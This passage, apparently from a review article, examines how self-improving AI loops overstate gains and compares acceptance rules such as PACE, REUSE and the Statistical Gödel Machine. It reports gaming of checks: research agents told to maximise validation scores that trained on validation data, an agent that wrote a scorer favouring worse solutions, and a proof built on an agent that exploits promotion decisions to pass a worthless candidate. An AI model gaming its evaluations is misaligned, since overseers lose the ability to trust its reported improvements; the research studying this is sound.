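Because a one-sentence instruction is easy to improve, Hu and Tang also restarted a loop from a competent instruction that Qwen3.5-4B had written in an earlier run. On TREC, only 5% of the rewrites then improved on the current instruction.

They also tested two widely available prompt optimizers. GEPA shows a language model examples of failures, collects the rewritten instructions in a pool and returns the one with the best validation score. The validation set serves as the selection set. MIPROv2 writes a fixed list of instructions at the start, 16 in these runs, and then searches among them. A 27B model wrote the instructions for Qwen3.5-4B.

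The table compares the gain in points on the selection set with the gain on 600 held-out items. The loop results are averages over eight seeds and the optimizer results over five.

| Method and task | Reported, 16 items | Held-out, 16 items | Reported, 256 items | Held-out, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, competent start, TREC | +14.8 | −1.5 | +6.0 | +4.6 |
| Loop, competent start, Banking77 | +11.7 | +0.2 | +3.6 | +2.0 |
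| GEPA, TREC | +38.8 | +19.2 | +15.9 | +18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | +18.8 | +1.2 | +2.9 | +1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | +6.2 | −0.9 | +1.0 | −0.4 |
| GEPA, strong start, TREC | +25.0 | +1.6 | +3.0 | +0.8 |
| GEPA, strong start, Banking77 | +25.0 | +4.1 | +3.7 | +1.9 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | +11.2 | +5.8 | +12.1 | +11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | +5.0 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +0.1 |

In several rows there was almost nothing to gain, yet the reported gains with 16 items were still 5 to 25 points. Hu and Tang added four of the eight seeds for the competent starts after seeing results from the first four, so they treat those combined results as exploratory.

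The small set sometimes produced a system about as good as the large set did. GEPA's held-out gain on TREC was about 19 points with either set, because testing each candidate on only 16 items let it try far more candidates within the same budget. When Hu and Tang ran GEPA for more than twice as long, its pool held 91 programs with 16 items and only 9 with 256, and the held-out gains were still similar. But MIPROv2 had the same number of trials with either set, and its held-out gain on TREC was roughly twice as large with the larger set.

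MIPROv2 returned the original instruction in three of its ten runs with 16 items, but only because six to nine instructions tied for the best score and the software kept the first one. These results concern only the validation scores used to choose a candidate. The GEPA paper reports its results on separate test sets.

### Lock-in

A reused set can also make a loop reject good candidates. Suppose the incumbent truly passes 50% of tasks but, by luck, passed 60 of the 100 in the selection set. The loop then proposes a candidate that truly passes 55%. If the candidate's luck is independent of the incumbent's, it has only about a 13% chance of passing more than 60 tasks. If the incumbent had scored an accurate 50, the candidate would have about an 82% chance of beating it. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. The effect is weaker if the candidate shares the incumbent's luck, for example because it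 is a light edit of the same text.

As expected, the incumbent's score became more inflated over the rounds in their greedy loops. With 16 items, it was too high by an average of 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 points in rounds 11 to 20, after correcting for the starting instruction's own error. The gains from accepted changes were overstated by 5.2 points on average, about half of what the fresh-task model gives, because the incumbent's score already included much of the luck.

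Lock-in can protect a loop from harmful changes. If most candidates are harmful, an incumbent with an inflated score blocks many of them. In one exploratory comparison on TREC with 64 items, Hu and Tang drew a fresh selection set every round instead of reusing one. The loops accepted 33 changes over three runs instead of 16, but gained 14.4 points instead of 21.3. This protection may be one reason why the decline on Banking77 did not appear.

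It also makes a series of rejections harder to interpret. In runs with 256 items, the share of candidates that beat the incumbent on the selection set fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20. The share that beat the incumbent by at least 1.8 points on held-out items fell almost as steeply, so the loop had probably run out of clear improvements. With 16 items, a similar series of rejections could occur because the incumbent had scored well by luck. Testing the incumbent again on new tasks would help distinguish these two causes.

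### A small audit set

A developer can check the final gain with an audit set, a small held-out set on which the loop scores only the starting version and the final one. Hu and Tang tried this on 151 runs with 16 selection items. The true gain averaged 6.2 points, but the loops reported gains that were too high by an average of 10.8 points. The typical error of a single report (the root-mean-square error) was 15.5 points.

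An audit with 64 items removed the average bias and reduced the typical error to 5.7 points. It needed 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the loop had already used to score candidates. Doubling the audit set reduced the error only to 4.4 points. An audit of this size can expose a false gain of 25 points, but it cannot distinguish a gain of 3 points from no gain. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting a 3-point gain would take a few hundred items.

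For loops with 256 selection items, the loop's own report was more accurate than the 64-item audit, with a typical error of 4.7 points compared with 6.7. The audit set must also stay out of the search, because it becomes another selection set if the developer restarts the loop whenever the audit result is disappointing.

### Benchmarks that survived years of reuse

Researchers could test these worries early in image classification, where they had compared models on the same public test sets for years. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) collected new test images for CIFAR-10, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 4 to 10% for a broad range of models, but the newest models lost less than the older ones. If repeated testing had caused the drop, the newest should have lost the most, because their designers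 had seen the most earlier results.

The same team repeated the exercise with ImageNet, a larger benchmark, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). The order of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. The improvements were real, although the old accuracy figures were too high for new images, probably because small differences in the images affect accuracy.

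Roelofs and colleagues then examined more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. Competitors there see their scores on one part of the test data while they work, and the organisers use another part for the final ranking. The researchers found little sign of substantial overfitting, as Arora and Zhang recount in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021).

Several features of these benchmarks may have limited overfitting. Bertran and colleagues cite work showing that competing models often make the same predictions, so there are fewer distinct candidates to choose from. They also cite evidence that a test with many possible answers is harder to overfit.

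### Short descriptions and research agents

Arora and Zhang offer another explanation. They ask how many words it would take to describe a model to an expert who fell asleep before the benchmark appeared. If a short description is enough, the model can't contain much information about the particular test items.

Bertran and colleagues tested this idea with AI research agents built on Claude Opus. An "explorer" agent tried to improve a model and saw only its validation scores. Its instructions, like Karpathy's, were not to stop. Another agent summarised the explorer's best strategy in at most 32 tokens, about one sentence. A fresh agent then had to reproduce the result from that summary and the training data, without seeing any validation scores.

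The tasks ranged from predicting incomes to generating images. In 38 of 41 cases, the fresh agent came within 5% of the explorer's score or beat it. With an empty note, the fresh agent only matched the explorer's first attempt, so the note contained useful information. The explorers' validation and held-out scores stayed close together on all eight datasets. In a separate experiment, explorers that learned only whether each model beat the previous best did about as well as those that saw full scores.

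The researchers then tried to cause overfitting. In several tasks with smaller validation sets, they gave explorers the validation examples and told them to maximise the score above all else. The explorers began training on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score, and in all 38 cases a fresh agent with a 128-token note failed to reproduce it. The method also wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64 checkpoints. It would miss subtler errors, because it counts a result within 5% as reproduced, and a lucky gain of one or two points fits easily within that margin.

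### What separates the two cases

Short descriptions alone do not explain why these agents did so much better than the prompt-rewriting loops. Hu and Tang's instructions were at most 180 words, and the scores were still badly inflated.

The size of the selection set matters more. Bertran and colleagues used at least 5,000 items in their ordinary runs, which gives an accuracy score a standard error of at most 0.7 points, compared with up to 12.5 points for 16 items. If a loop picked the best of a million equally good models with independent errors, the chosen model's score on 5,000 items would be only about 3.4 points too high.

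The room for improvement also matters, as it did in the AutoML searches. Years of progress on ImageNet and the 7-point gain in Sun and colleagues' greedy loop are large compared with the noise on tests of that size. These studies are good evidence that large gains on large sets are mostly real, but they provide little evidence about loops that start with nothing left to find. Hu and Tang's loops with competent starts are closer to that case, and even with 256 items, their reported gains were 1.4 to 1.6 points higher than their actual gains.

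An agent that can read the test items can train on them directly, while one that sees only scores learns about them slowly.

### A limit on what the loop can become

The results on short descriptions limit what a loop learns from the test. Wang, Dorchen and Jin instead limit the range of models the loop can reach. They measure this range by its VC dimension, the largest number of items that the models can label in every possible way. For example, polynomials of degree 15 can match any pattern of yes and no labels on 16 points along a line. A loop that can reach these polynomials can get a perfect score on any 16-item test of this kind, even if the labels are random.

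They warn about agents whose range of models grows without bound because such agents lose the general guarantee of being able to learn. An agent that changes itself keeps that guarantee if and only if the VC dimension of the full set of models it can reach stays below some fixed limit. An agent that raises the degree of its polynomial whenever this improves its score, with no maximum degree, has no such guarantee.

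With such a limit, a loop can safely reuse one validation set for any number of rounds. The error bound covers every model in the permitted range at once, so it doesn't matter how earlier scores influenced the choice of candidate. The developer must fix the range and the acceptance threshold before seeing the validation data, and a candidate must win by more than twice the error bound.

This requirement is hard to meet. Ignoring constant factors, a VC dimension of 100 and 10,000 validation items give an error bound of about 10 percentage points, so a candidate would have to win by more than 20. It is also harder to cap the complexity of an agent that can add tools, memory and code to itself than to cap the degree of a polynomial. The developer would need a proven limit on everything the agent could become, because the theorem assumes one.

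## Acceptance rules that can keep the current version

Every acceptance rule described here can keep the current version. Stricter rules require more evidence before replacing it, which prevents more mistaken replacements but also blocks more real improvements.

In the earlier paired comparison, the two versions disagreed on ten of 100 tasks, of which the candidate won seven and lost three. Greedy acceptance promotes this candidate, but McNemar's paired test at the 5% level keeps the incumbent because the p-value is 17%.

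### Select on one half, confirm on the other

A simple way to reduce the winner's curse is to split the selection set in half. The loop picks the best candidate on one half and promotes it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other. The winner's score on the first half is biased upward, but scores on the second half did not affect which candidate was picked.

In the earlier example of four worthless candidates and 16 tasks, greedy acceptance made a false promotion about 80% of the time. If the loop selects on eight tasks and confirms on the other eight, a worthless winner passes the second half only about 25% of the time. However, each comparison then uses half as many tasks, so its standard error is about 40% larger. The protection also weakens if the loop keeps reusing the same halves, because the confirmation half then influences which version later candidates build on.

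### A threshold that depends on the usual proposal

If most proposals are harmful, a small measured gain is more likely to be luck. Hu and Tang tested a Bayes rule that takes this into account. It needs the average true effect of a proposal (m), the spread of true effects (s) and the measurement error (e). If the errors are independent, the best estimate of a candidate's true gain is

estimated gain = m + s² / (s² + e²) × (measured gain − m)

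The loop promotes the candidate with the highest estimate if that estimate is above zero. This is the same as requiring a measured gain above −m × e² / s².

In the pilot runs for the 1.5B model on TREC, rewrites after the first round lowered accuracy by an average of 9.4 points, with a spread of 7.1 points. Given those results, a measured gain of 10 points on 16 tasks, with an error of 7.9 points, gives an estimated loss of 0.7 points, so the loop keeps the current version. To replace it, a rewrite would need a measured gain of more than 11.6 points. With 256 tasks, that threshold falls to 0.7 points because the measurement is much more reliable.

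The threshold can be very high if the candidates hardly differ. For the 7B model on Banking77, where the average effect was −0.2 points with a spread of 0.6, a candidate would need to gain 35 points on a 16-task test with the same error.

If the average proposal is good, the formula gives a negative threshold, so it can promote a candidate that scored worse than the current version. Hu and Tang therefore also required a positive measured gain. They added this condition after one version of the rule, which estimated the spread during the run, accepted candidates that had scored worse. Their full rule also accounts for the error that all candidates share.

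The main difficulty is getting the rule's inputs, which requires a pilot run with a large evaluation set. When Hu and Tang used inputs from a different task, the rule still avoided the losses from greedy acceptance but did no better than an ordinary 5% significance test.

### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) introduced a rule for machine-learning competitions, in which teams repeatedly submit models and see their scores on the same hidden data. Organisers often limited submissions or rounded the scores, with little theory about how much either helped.

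The Ladder shows a new score only if a submission beats the team's previous best by more than a fixed step. Suppose the step is 1 percentage point and the best score so far is 70%. If the next submission scores 70.6%, the displayed score stays at 70%, and the team learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement. If it scores 72.3%, the displayed score rises to 72%, rounded to the nearest step. An improvement loop using this rule would keep the current version whenever the displayed score didn't change.

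Blum and Hardt prove that the score the Ladder displays stays accurate even if teams adapt their submissions to earlier results. This is consistent with the hardness results for reused data because the Ladder only has to be accurate about the best submission so far, not every submission.

According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), guaranteeing that the displayed score's error stays below ε takes roughly M/ε³ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, where M is the number of accounts a participant controls. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many examples, compared with four times for a fixed list of models. The guarantee concerns the accuracy of the displayed score, so a particular increase in the score could still be luck.

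### PACE: betting on each disagreement

*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) turns the comparison into a series of bets. The loop runs the candidate and the current version on one task after another and ignores tasks on which they agree. It starts with a wealth of 1 and bets half its wealth on the candidate at each disagreement, so a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The loop promotes the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20. If the tasks run out first, it keeps the current version.

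The threshold of 20 is 1 divided by the permitted error rate of 0.05. A worthless candidate wins at most half of the disagreements, so the bets can't raise the average wealth above its starting value of 1. If more than 5% of worthless candidates reached 20, a bettor who always stopped there would have an average wealth above 1, which is impossible. This holds no matter when the loop stops, so it can check the result after every task without raising the error rate.

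The candidate needs at least eight wins, and eight in a row bring the wealth to 25.6. In the example with seven wins and three losses, the final wealth is 2.1. Even if all seven wins came first, the wealth would peak at 17.1, and the loop would keep the incumbent.

The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so 100 worthless candidates could still produce five false promotions on average. The proof also doesn't cover candidates shaped by earlier results on the same tasks.

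Shawn tested the rule on small Qwen2.5 models, using a language model to edit their prompts, 40 tasks to select edits, and 120 separate tasks to check the results. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, so removing it was a known improvement. Greedy acceptance averaged three or more promotions per run, and 30 to 42% of them brought no gain on the separate tasks. PACE made only the correct promotion and used about 18% fewer evaluations. A paired test with a fixed number of tasks did equally well because the improvement was so large.

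In the other experiment, no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied between attempts. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 promotions per run, 72 to 100% of them false, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points. PACE promoted almost nothing, and accuracy stayed at its starting level. The exact shares of false promotions are uncertain because a check on 120 tasks can't distinguish a small gain from none, but there was too little improvement available to justify so many promotions.

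### The Statistical Gödel Machine: one budget for the whole run

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that limits the chance of making even one false promotion in an entire run. It replaces the original Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test. The loop can use development data to find a promising candidate. It then freezes the candidate, the current version and the test procedure, reserves part of an error budget, and compares the two versions on fresh evidence. If the candidate fails, the loop keeps the current version and doesn't get that part of the budget back.

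To keep the overall error rate within 5%, the loop can allow the kth test an error rate of 0.05 / (k(k + 1)). This gives 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.42% for the third. The total never exceeds 5%, however many tests follow. The loop must keep its count of tests after a restart, and a candidate must not be able to change the test or the record of how much of the 5% has been used.

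The guarantee doesn't mean that the loop will improve anything. As Wu and colleagues point out, a rule that rejects every proposal also avoids false promotions. In one of their simulations, a rule that accepted any change with a positive result on eight tasks made at least one false promotion in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. They also applied the full procedure to an image classifier, where it accepted one candidate and rejected the next. This shows that the procedure can run, but two attempts are too few to show how often it makes errors.

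Collecting fresh evidence can take thousands of tasks. Suppose the two versions disagree on 10% of tasks and the candidate is 2 percentage points better. On the first attempt, a paired test needs about 2,000 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting this gain, and on the tenth it needs about 4,300. Researchers are still working on guarantees of this kind, for example in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026).

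### REUSE: only "promoted" or "not promoted"

Sun and colleagues designed REUSE to give a similar guarantee while testing every candidate on the same selection set. The agent that writes the candidates may use separate development data freely, but it sees no scores from the selection set, only whether the loop promoted a candidate and, if so, which one.

The selection set can then influence new candidates only through the history of promotions. As in Dwork and colleagues' argument, an ordinary test is valid for any one history, so REUSE divides the 5% budget among all the histories that could have occurred. With K candidates per round, each comparison in round t after p promotions gets

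share = 0.05 × 1/(t(t + 1)) × 1/((p + 1)(p + 2)) ÷ (H × K)

where H is the number of possible histories with p promotions. Half of the share goes to the test, and the other half pays for a lower bound on the size of the gain.

In the first round, there is only one possible history. With eight candidates, the share is 0.05 × 1/2 × 1/2 ÷ 8 = 0.00156, and half of it is 0.00078. A candidate that wins all n of its disagreements has a p-value of (1/2)ⁿ. Ten wins give 0.00098, which is above 0.00078, and 11 give 0.00049. A promotion therefore requires at least 11 disagreements, and a candidate with exactly 11 must win them all.

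Suppose the loop has made two promotions by round 10. They could have happened in any two of the nine earlier rounds (36 possibilities), and each could have involved any of eight candidates (64 combinations), which gives 2,304 histories. The share is 0.05 × 1/110 × 1/12 ÷ (2,304 × 8), or about 2.06 billionths, and half of it is 1.03 billionths. The p-value is 1.86 billionths for 29 straight wins and 0.93 billionths for 30, so the candidate now needs 30 straight wins.

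A candidate can also pass despite some losses. If its results differ from the incumbent's on 100 tasks, it must win at least 67 of them to pass in the first round, or at least 80 in round 10 after two promotions.

Failed rounds use up much less of the budget than promotions do. With no earlier promotions, 17 straight wins would be enough in round 10, and 25 would be enough in round 200. A loop can therefore record a long series of null results and still detect a later improvement.

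The table compares the minimum evidence under a 5% limit, assuming the candidate never loses a task. The Statistical Gödel Machine row also assumes an exact paired test.

| Rule | Straight wins needed |
|---|---|
| Greedy acceptance | 1 |
| Paired test at 5% | 5 |
| PACE | 8 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, first attempt | 6 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, tenth attempt | 12 |
| REUSE, first round | 11 |
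| REUSE, round 10, no earlier promotions | 17 |
| REUSE, round 10, two earlier promotions | 30 |

PACE needs more wins than the single paired test because it can stop after any task.

### The Covertype experiment

Sun and colleagues compared REUSE with other rules on Covertype, the forest dataset they used for their greedy loop. They tested every rule with the same setup as that loop, with 200 rounds of up to eight proposals each and 30 runs for each size of selection set. The model that wrote the proposals, Qwen2.5-7B, also had access to results on 20,000 development examples.

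The "elite" loop in the table edits one of the four best-scoring versions found so far, as some evolutionary search systems do. The 5% test is a simplified version of PACE that omits betting. The Bonferroni rule divides the 5% equally among all 1,600 possible comparisons in a run.

| Rule | False promotions, 2,000 items | Gain in points | False promotions, 10,000 items | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
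| Greedy | 75 of 390 | 7.04 | 71 of 426 | 7.19 |
| Elite | 89 of 429 | 6.72 | 59 of 410 | 6.85 |
| Paired test at 5% | 4 of 193 | 6.45 | 3 of 243 | 7.23 |
| Bonferroni | 0 of 38 | 2.35 | 0 of 194 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.02 | 0 of 177 | 7.19 |

The elite loop had the highest rate of false promotions, at 20.7% with 2,000 items. REUSE made none in 274 promotions, and its final gains were practically the same as those of greedy acceptance. Greedy acceptance made frequent but small mistakes, the worst of which lowered accuracy by 0.9 points.

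REUSE had an important advantage in this experiment because it screened candidates on the development data first and submitted only one at a time to the selection set, rather than testing eight there every round. In a follow-up with ten new runs, it used the selection set only about four times per run. Having fewer submissions also made the test much easier to pass, since there were fewer possible histories. On the fourth submission after two promotions, 15 straight wins would be enough.

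Sun and colleagues also ran a version that tested one candidate on the selection set in every round. This version also made no false promotions, but it averaged only one promotion per run with 2,000 items and 3.3 with 10,000. Much of REUSE's progress with the smaller set therefore seems to depend on the screening.

One experiment tested what the final test contributed by weakening the screening to only 500 development examples. In ten runs with 10,000 selection items, REUSE promoted 47 real improvements and rejected all nine submissions that brought no gain. Without the final test, the loop made six false promotions. Final accuracy did not differ significantly with and without the final test.

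### Whole runs with small selection sets

Hu and Tang's preregistered study is less favourable to strict rules. The table shows their results with 16 selection items, over eight runs in each of four settings. A harmful change is one that lowered accuracy on the held-out items.

| Rule | Harmful changes among those accepted | Gain, 1.5B TREC | Gain, 7B TREC | Gain, 1.5B Banking77 | Gain, 1.5B GSM8K |
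|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 19 of 69 | +13.7 | +14.0 | −0.6 | +1.5 |
| Select, then confirm | 5 of 31 | +15.8 | +7.6 | −2.3 | +1.1 |
| Bayes rule | 15 of 50 | +12.4 | +11.5 | +0.5 | −4.3 |
| Paired test at 5% | 0 of 3 | +6.3 | +1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

No rule clearly beat greedy acceptance. On average, the Bayes rule ended 2.1 points lower and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. The Bayes rule did significantly worse on GSM8K, where its inputs came from a single pilot run.

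The paired test was strict, accepting only three changes in 32 runs. On Banking77 it accepted none, which was close to the best possible result because the loops found almost nothing to gain there. But on TREC, where there were many real improvements, it missed most of the gain, giving up 7 points with the smaller model and 12 with the larger one.

The rules looked better in Hu and Tang's replay of single decisions on fresh items. With 16 items, the average greedy decision lost 0.47 points, while the Bayes rule gained 0.28 and PACE gained 0.02. The Bayes rule did better mainly because it accepted a change in only 8% of decisions, compared with 44% for greedy acceptance. The changes it accepted were harmful 59% of the time, about the same rate as under greedy acceptance.

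### Why the results differ

Neither study shows that strict rules produce better systems than greedy acceptance. Even on Covertype, REUSE only matched greedy acceptance's final gain. REUSE lost almost nothing by being strict, but the paired test lost up to 12 points on TREC.

The size of the selection set explains much of this. A rule that requires five straight wins can rarely accept anything on 16 tasks. The same effect appears within the Covertype experiment, where the Bonferroni rule gained 2.35 points with 2,000 items and 6.90 with 10,000. Hu and Tang did not test REUSE, but it would have been almost unusable on their small sets, because with four candidates per round, a promotion would have needed at least ten wins in 16 tasks.

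The agents also received different feedback. On Covertype, the model received each proposal's score on 20,000 development examples, so it could keep making progress while the selection set stayed hidden. In Hu and Tang's loops, the model was given four mistakes from a separate pool and no scores. If the rule rejected a good rewrite, the next round started again from the old instruction.

The tasks differed too. On Covertype, most promotions under greedy acceptance were real improvements, so a stricter rule had little damage to prevent. In Hu and Tang's loops, later rewrites were mostly harmful. That should favour strict rules, but lock-in may already have protected the greedy loops.

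Lock-in may also help explain why greedy acceptance did more damage in Shawn's experiment than in Hu and Tang's. Shawn's models could answer the same task differently on each attempt, so the current version's lucky score may not have lasted from one round to the next. Hu and Tang stored each answer and reused it, so a lucky score persisted. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

### The cost in small improvements

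Sun and colleagues calculate the smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect. If d is the share of tasks on which the versions disagree and n is the number of selection items, it is approximately

√(2 × d × ln(2 / share) / n)

With eight candidates, 10% disagreement and 2,000 items, this is 2.7 points in the first round and 4.5 points in round 10 after two promotions. With 10,000 items, it is 1.2 and 2.0 points. If the agent finds ten separate improvements worth 1 point each, the loop may reject them all, although together they could be worth 10 points. The screening on Covertype reduced this problem because the loop could combine several small improvements on the development data before testing the result.

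Shawn found a similar drawback in an experiment with a less harmful starting instruction. Greedy acceptance gained 18 points and PACE gained 14, although 17% of greedy acceptance's promotions were false. Shawn also tried a rule that controlled errors across rounds, but it was so strict that it sometimes missed the real improvement.

This drawback is partly unavoidable if the guarantee must hold for every possible agent. For a broad class of threshold rules, Sun and colleagues prove that the required evidence must grow with the number of promotions at roughly the same rate as in REUSE. Otherwise, an agent that sees only the promotion decisions can use them to find chance patterns in the selection set and combine these into a worthless candidate that passes. Their proof uses an agent designed to do this, so a milder rule may work well with an ordinary agent, but without the same guarantee.

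A null result under these rules is more informative if the developer also reports the smallest gain that the test could have detected.

### A self-improving agent that kept its original version

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that can propose changes to its own prompts, tools and notes. It can also choose a research problem, write a program to check solutions and search for a better one without human help. Three such runs tied the best published result, and the system reported them as ties. In one run, the agent had written a score that ranked worse solutions higher, and none of the system's checks detected the error. That tie is therefore weak evidence that a better solution was hard to find.

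A separate program, which the agent can't modify, decides whether to accept changes to the agent. It compares the revised agent with the current one on two groups of tasks, one of them held out. It accepts the revision if neither score falls by more than 0.03 and the cost is no more than 1.5 times that of the current version. A human reviews any gain above 0.3.

Unlike the other rules, this one doesn't require any improvement, so it could accept a series of changes that each make the agent slightly worse. Wu and colleagues note that earlier research on updating medical prediction models had identified this problem under the name "bio-creep".

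The program has judged only one revision that the agent derived from its own experience. The system had reviewed 16 earlier runs and added four lessons to its notes, such as not repeating searches that earlier notes already covered. The revised agent scored 0.944 on the first group of tasks, compared with 0.927 for the original. Both scored 1.000 on the held-out tasks, so those tasks could not show an improvement. The program rejected the revised agent because it cost 2.02 times as much to run.

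If the revision had been cheaper, the program would have accepted it, even though Ganesan considers its 0.017 gain to be within the noise. The rejection therefore doesn't show that the acceptance rule can detect a null result. Ganesan reached the null result by examining the evidence, and reported that the original version had produced all the discoveries and that there was no evidence yet that the system had improved itself on these problems.

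## Reported gains measured against a system that did not change

A frozen control is an unchanged system that goes through the same evaluation as a changed one. The developer retests the old version as if it were new and counts the apparent improvements, all of which are false. A formula can also estimate how many false improvements to expect, but it covers only the sources of noise that the developer knows about, while a frozen control also includes the unknown ones.

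### An untrained model that seemed to learn

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) used frozen controls to study self-training, in which a language model generates answers, filters them and trains on those that pass. They tracked which individual problems their model, Qwen3-8B, started or stopped solving, because average accuracy can rise while a model loses the ability to solve some problems.

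The untrained model first attempted the same 200 maths problems from the MATH-500 benchmark twice, giving one answer per problem each time. In the second pass, it solved 6 problems that it had failed before and failed 9 that it had solved. If someone had trained the model between the two passes, the net loss of 3 problems would have looked like an effect of the training.

The model's answers could differ between passes even though it always chose the most likely next word, because a server processes many requests together and the grouping can slightly change the calculations. In a separate test with 64 requests at a time, 16 of the 200 results changed between passes. With one request at a time, only 4 changed.

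Xu and colleagues therefore collected 128 answers per problem, with some randomness in the choice of words. A problem counted as learned only if its success rate ended above 59%, and as lost only if it ended below 41%. By this measure, the untrained model lost one problem and learned none.

### "Expansion" without training

Self-training might only make a model more reliable on problems it already solves occasionally, or it might teach the model to solve new ones. Researchers try to tell these apart with an expansion rate. They take the problems the original model never solved in many attempts and count how many the trained model solves at least once.

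Xu and colleagues calculated the expansion rate for the untrained model on 60 problems from AIME, a US maths competition. In one evaluation, the model failed all 128 attempts at each of 25 problems. In the next, it solved 7 of those 25 at least once, an expansion rate of 28% without any training.

Rare successes explain this. If a model solves a problem in 0.5% of attempts, it has a 53% chance of failing all of its first 128 attempts. It has a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128, which would make the problem look newly solvable.

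Requiring two correct answers would have excluded all seven "new" problems, which had exactly one each, but it does not eliminate false expansion. Xu and colleagues began each of their training experiments with a fresh evaluation of the untrained model, which gave them eleven evaluations and 110 ordered before-and-after pairs. Across these pairs, the false expansion rate averaged 17.6% when one correct answer was enough and 5.8% when the rule required two. Majority-vote self-training, which trains on the model's most common answer to each problem, had a rate of 4.8% under the stricter rule, lower than the average for no training.

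Requiring five correct answers reduced the false rate to 0.3%, but such a strict rule misses real progress. If training raised a model's success rate from zero to 2%, the model would reach five correct answers in 128 attempts only about one time in nine. The right threshold also depends on the benchmark. On MATH-500, requiring two correct answers left a false rate of 12.8%.

### A test against a pooled baseline

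Xu and colleagues replaced the threshold with a statistical test for each problem. They compared the trained model's 128 attempts at each problem with a baseline of 1,408 attempts, combined from the eleven evaluations of the untrained model.

Suppose the untrained model never solved a problem in 1,408 attempts and the trained model solved it once in 128. If training changed nothing, that one success was equally likely to fall anywhere in the 1,536 attempts. It had a 1 in 12 chance of falling among the trained model's 128, so the p-value is 8.3%. If the trained model had solved it twice, the p-value would be 0.7%, and for three times, 0.06%. Because the test covers 60 problems, Xu and colleagues also limited the expected share of detections that are false to 5%.

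To check the test, they removed each evaluation of the untrained model from the baseline in turn and treated it as the result of training. The test detected no improvement in any of the eleven cases. (Eleven cases can't rule out an occasional false detection, and the true rate could be as high as 24% of evaluations.)

A frozen control also needs enough repetitions. With only four evaluations of the untrained model, the estimated false expansion rate under the two-answer rule ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%, depending on which four. With nine, the estimate stayed within 2 percentage points of the value from all eleven.

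### What self-training and distillation really changed

The comparison included distillation, in which the model trains on answers from a stronger model, here gpt-oss-120b. STaR is a form of self-training that keeps only answers known to be correct. All methods used the same stream of practice problems, which did not overlap with the test. The table gives the change in AIME accuracy in points and the number of problems with a detected improvement, grouped by how often the untrained model had solved them in 1,408 attempts. Where three values appear, they come from three runs with different random seeds.

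| Training | Accuracy | Never solved (10 problems) | Solved 1–5 times (12) | Solved more often (38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 0, 1, 0 | 2, 0, 0 | 17, 3, 4 |
| STaR | +1.8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Distillation | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 3, 4, 2 | 7, 7, 6 | 26, 26, 25 |
| None (frozen control) | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Distillation improved results on 8 to 11 of the 22 problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times. Self-training improved results on at most two. A third form of self-training, which used the majority vote as a reward in reinforcement learning, improved results on one, but the model trained this way ended up repeating itself endlessly.

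The evidence is weaker for the ten problems that the untrained model had never solved. Across all repetitions, distillation improved results on five of them and the self-training methods together improved results on two, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35). The study doesn't settle whether either approach taught the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. It also covers only one model family and three short rounds of training.

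Self-training had real effects, both good and bad. On 1,163 problems that the model solved about half the time, STaR raised accuracy by 5.6 points. But after STaR the model also failed 106 problems it had solved before, and after majority-vote training it failed 88. A frozen control with the same number of evaluations typically failed 8.

A frozen control can't detect every error. The distilled model copied its teacher's long-winded style, and on these 1,163 problems the share of its answers cut off by the length limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3% after one round. The grader marked those answers wrong, so distillation appeared to destroy more abilities than any other method. The control didn't reveal this error because an unchanged model keeps its style.

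### How many runs a comparison needs

Majority-vote training raised AIME accuracy with one seed and lowered it with another, even though the method and the practice problems were the same. Repeatedly testing a frozen model doesn't reveal this variation, because it comes from the improvement process.

Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, measured both kinds of variation in loops that improve an agent without retraining its model. Of the seven methods they tested, four revise prompts, written skills or notes, and three change the agent's scaffold (the instructions, tools and code around the model). They completed 1,030 runs across six models and evaluated each run's final product 8 or 16 times.

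They split the variance of a reported score into two parts:

variance of one reported score = σ² + τ²

The evaluation noise, σ, is how much the score varies when the same product is retested. The run-to-run difference, τ, is how much true quality varies between products of the same method. For the scaffold method AHE with GPT-5.4 nano on SpreadsheetBench, a test of spreadsheet editing, σ was 1.9 points and τ was 12.2, so retesting one product would reveal little about how well the method usually works. For the skill-writing method Trace2Skill with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, σ was 4.1 points and τ was estimated at zero, so retesting would help a great deal.

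To decide whether one particular product beats the starting version, a developer needs to overcome only σ. To decide whether one method beats another, a researcher has to overcome both. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ at the 5% significance level, each method needs about

runs = 15.7 × (σ² + τ²) / Δ²

Nine papers on such methods reported 171 comparisons with a rival method, and the median lead was 3.4 points. On Terminal-Bench, a single reported score typically has a standard deviation of 4.1 points, so detecting a 3.4-point lead takes about 23 runs per method (15.7 × 4.1² / 3.4²). The papers almost always reported a single score, and none estimated its variance.

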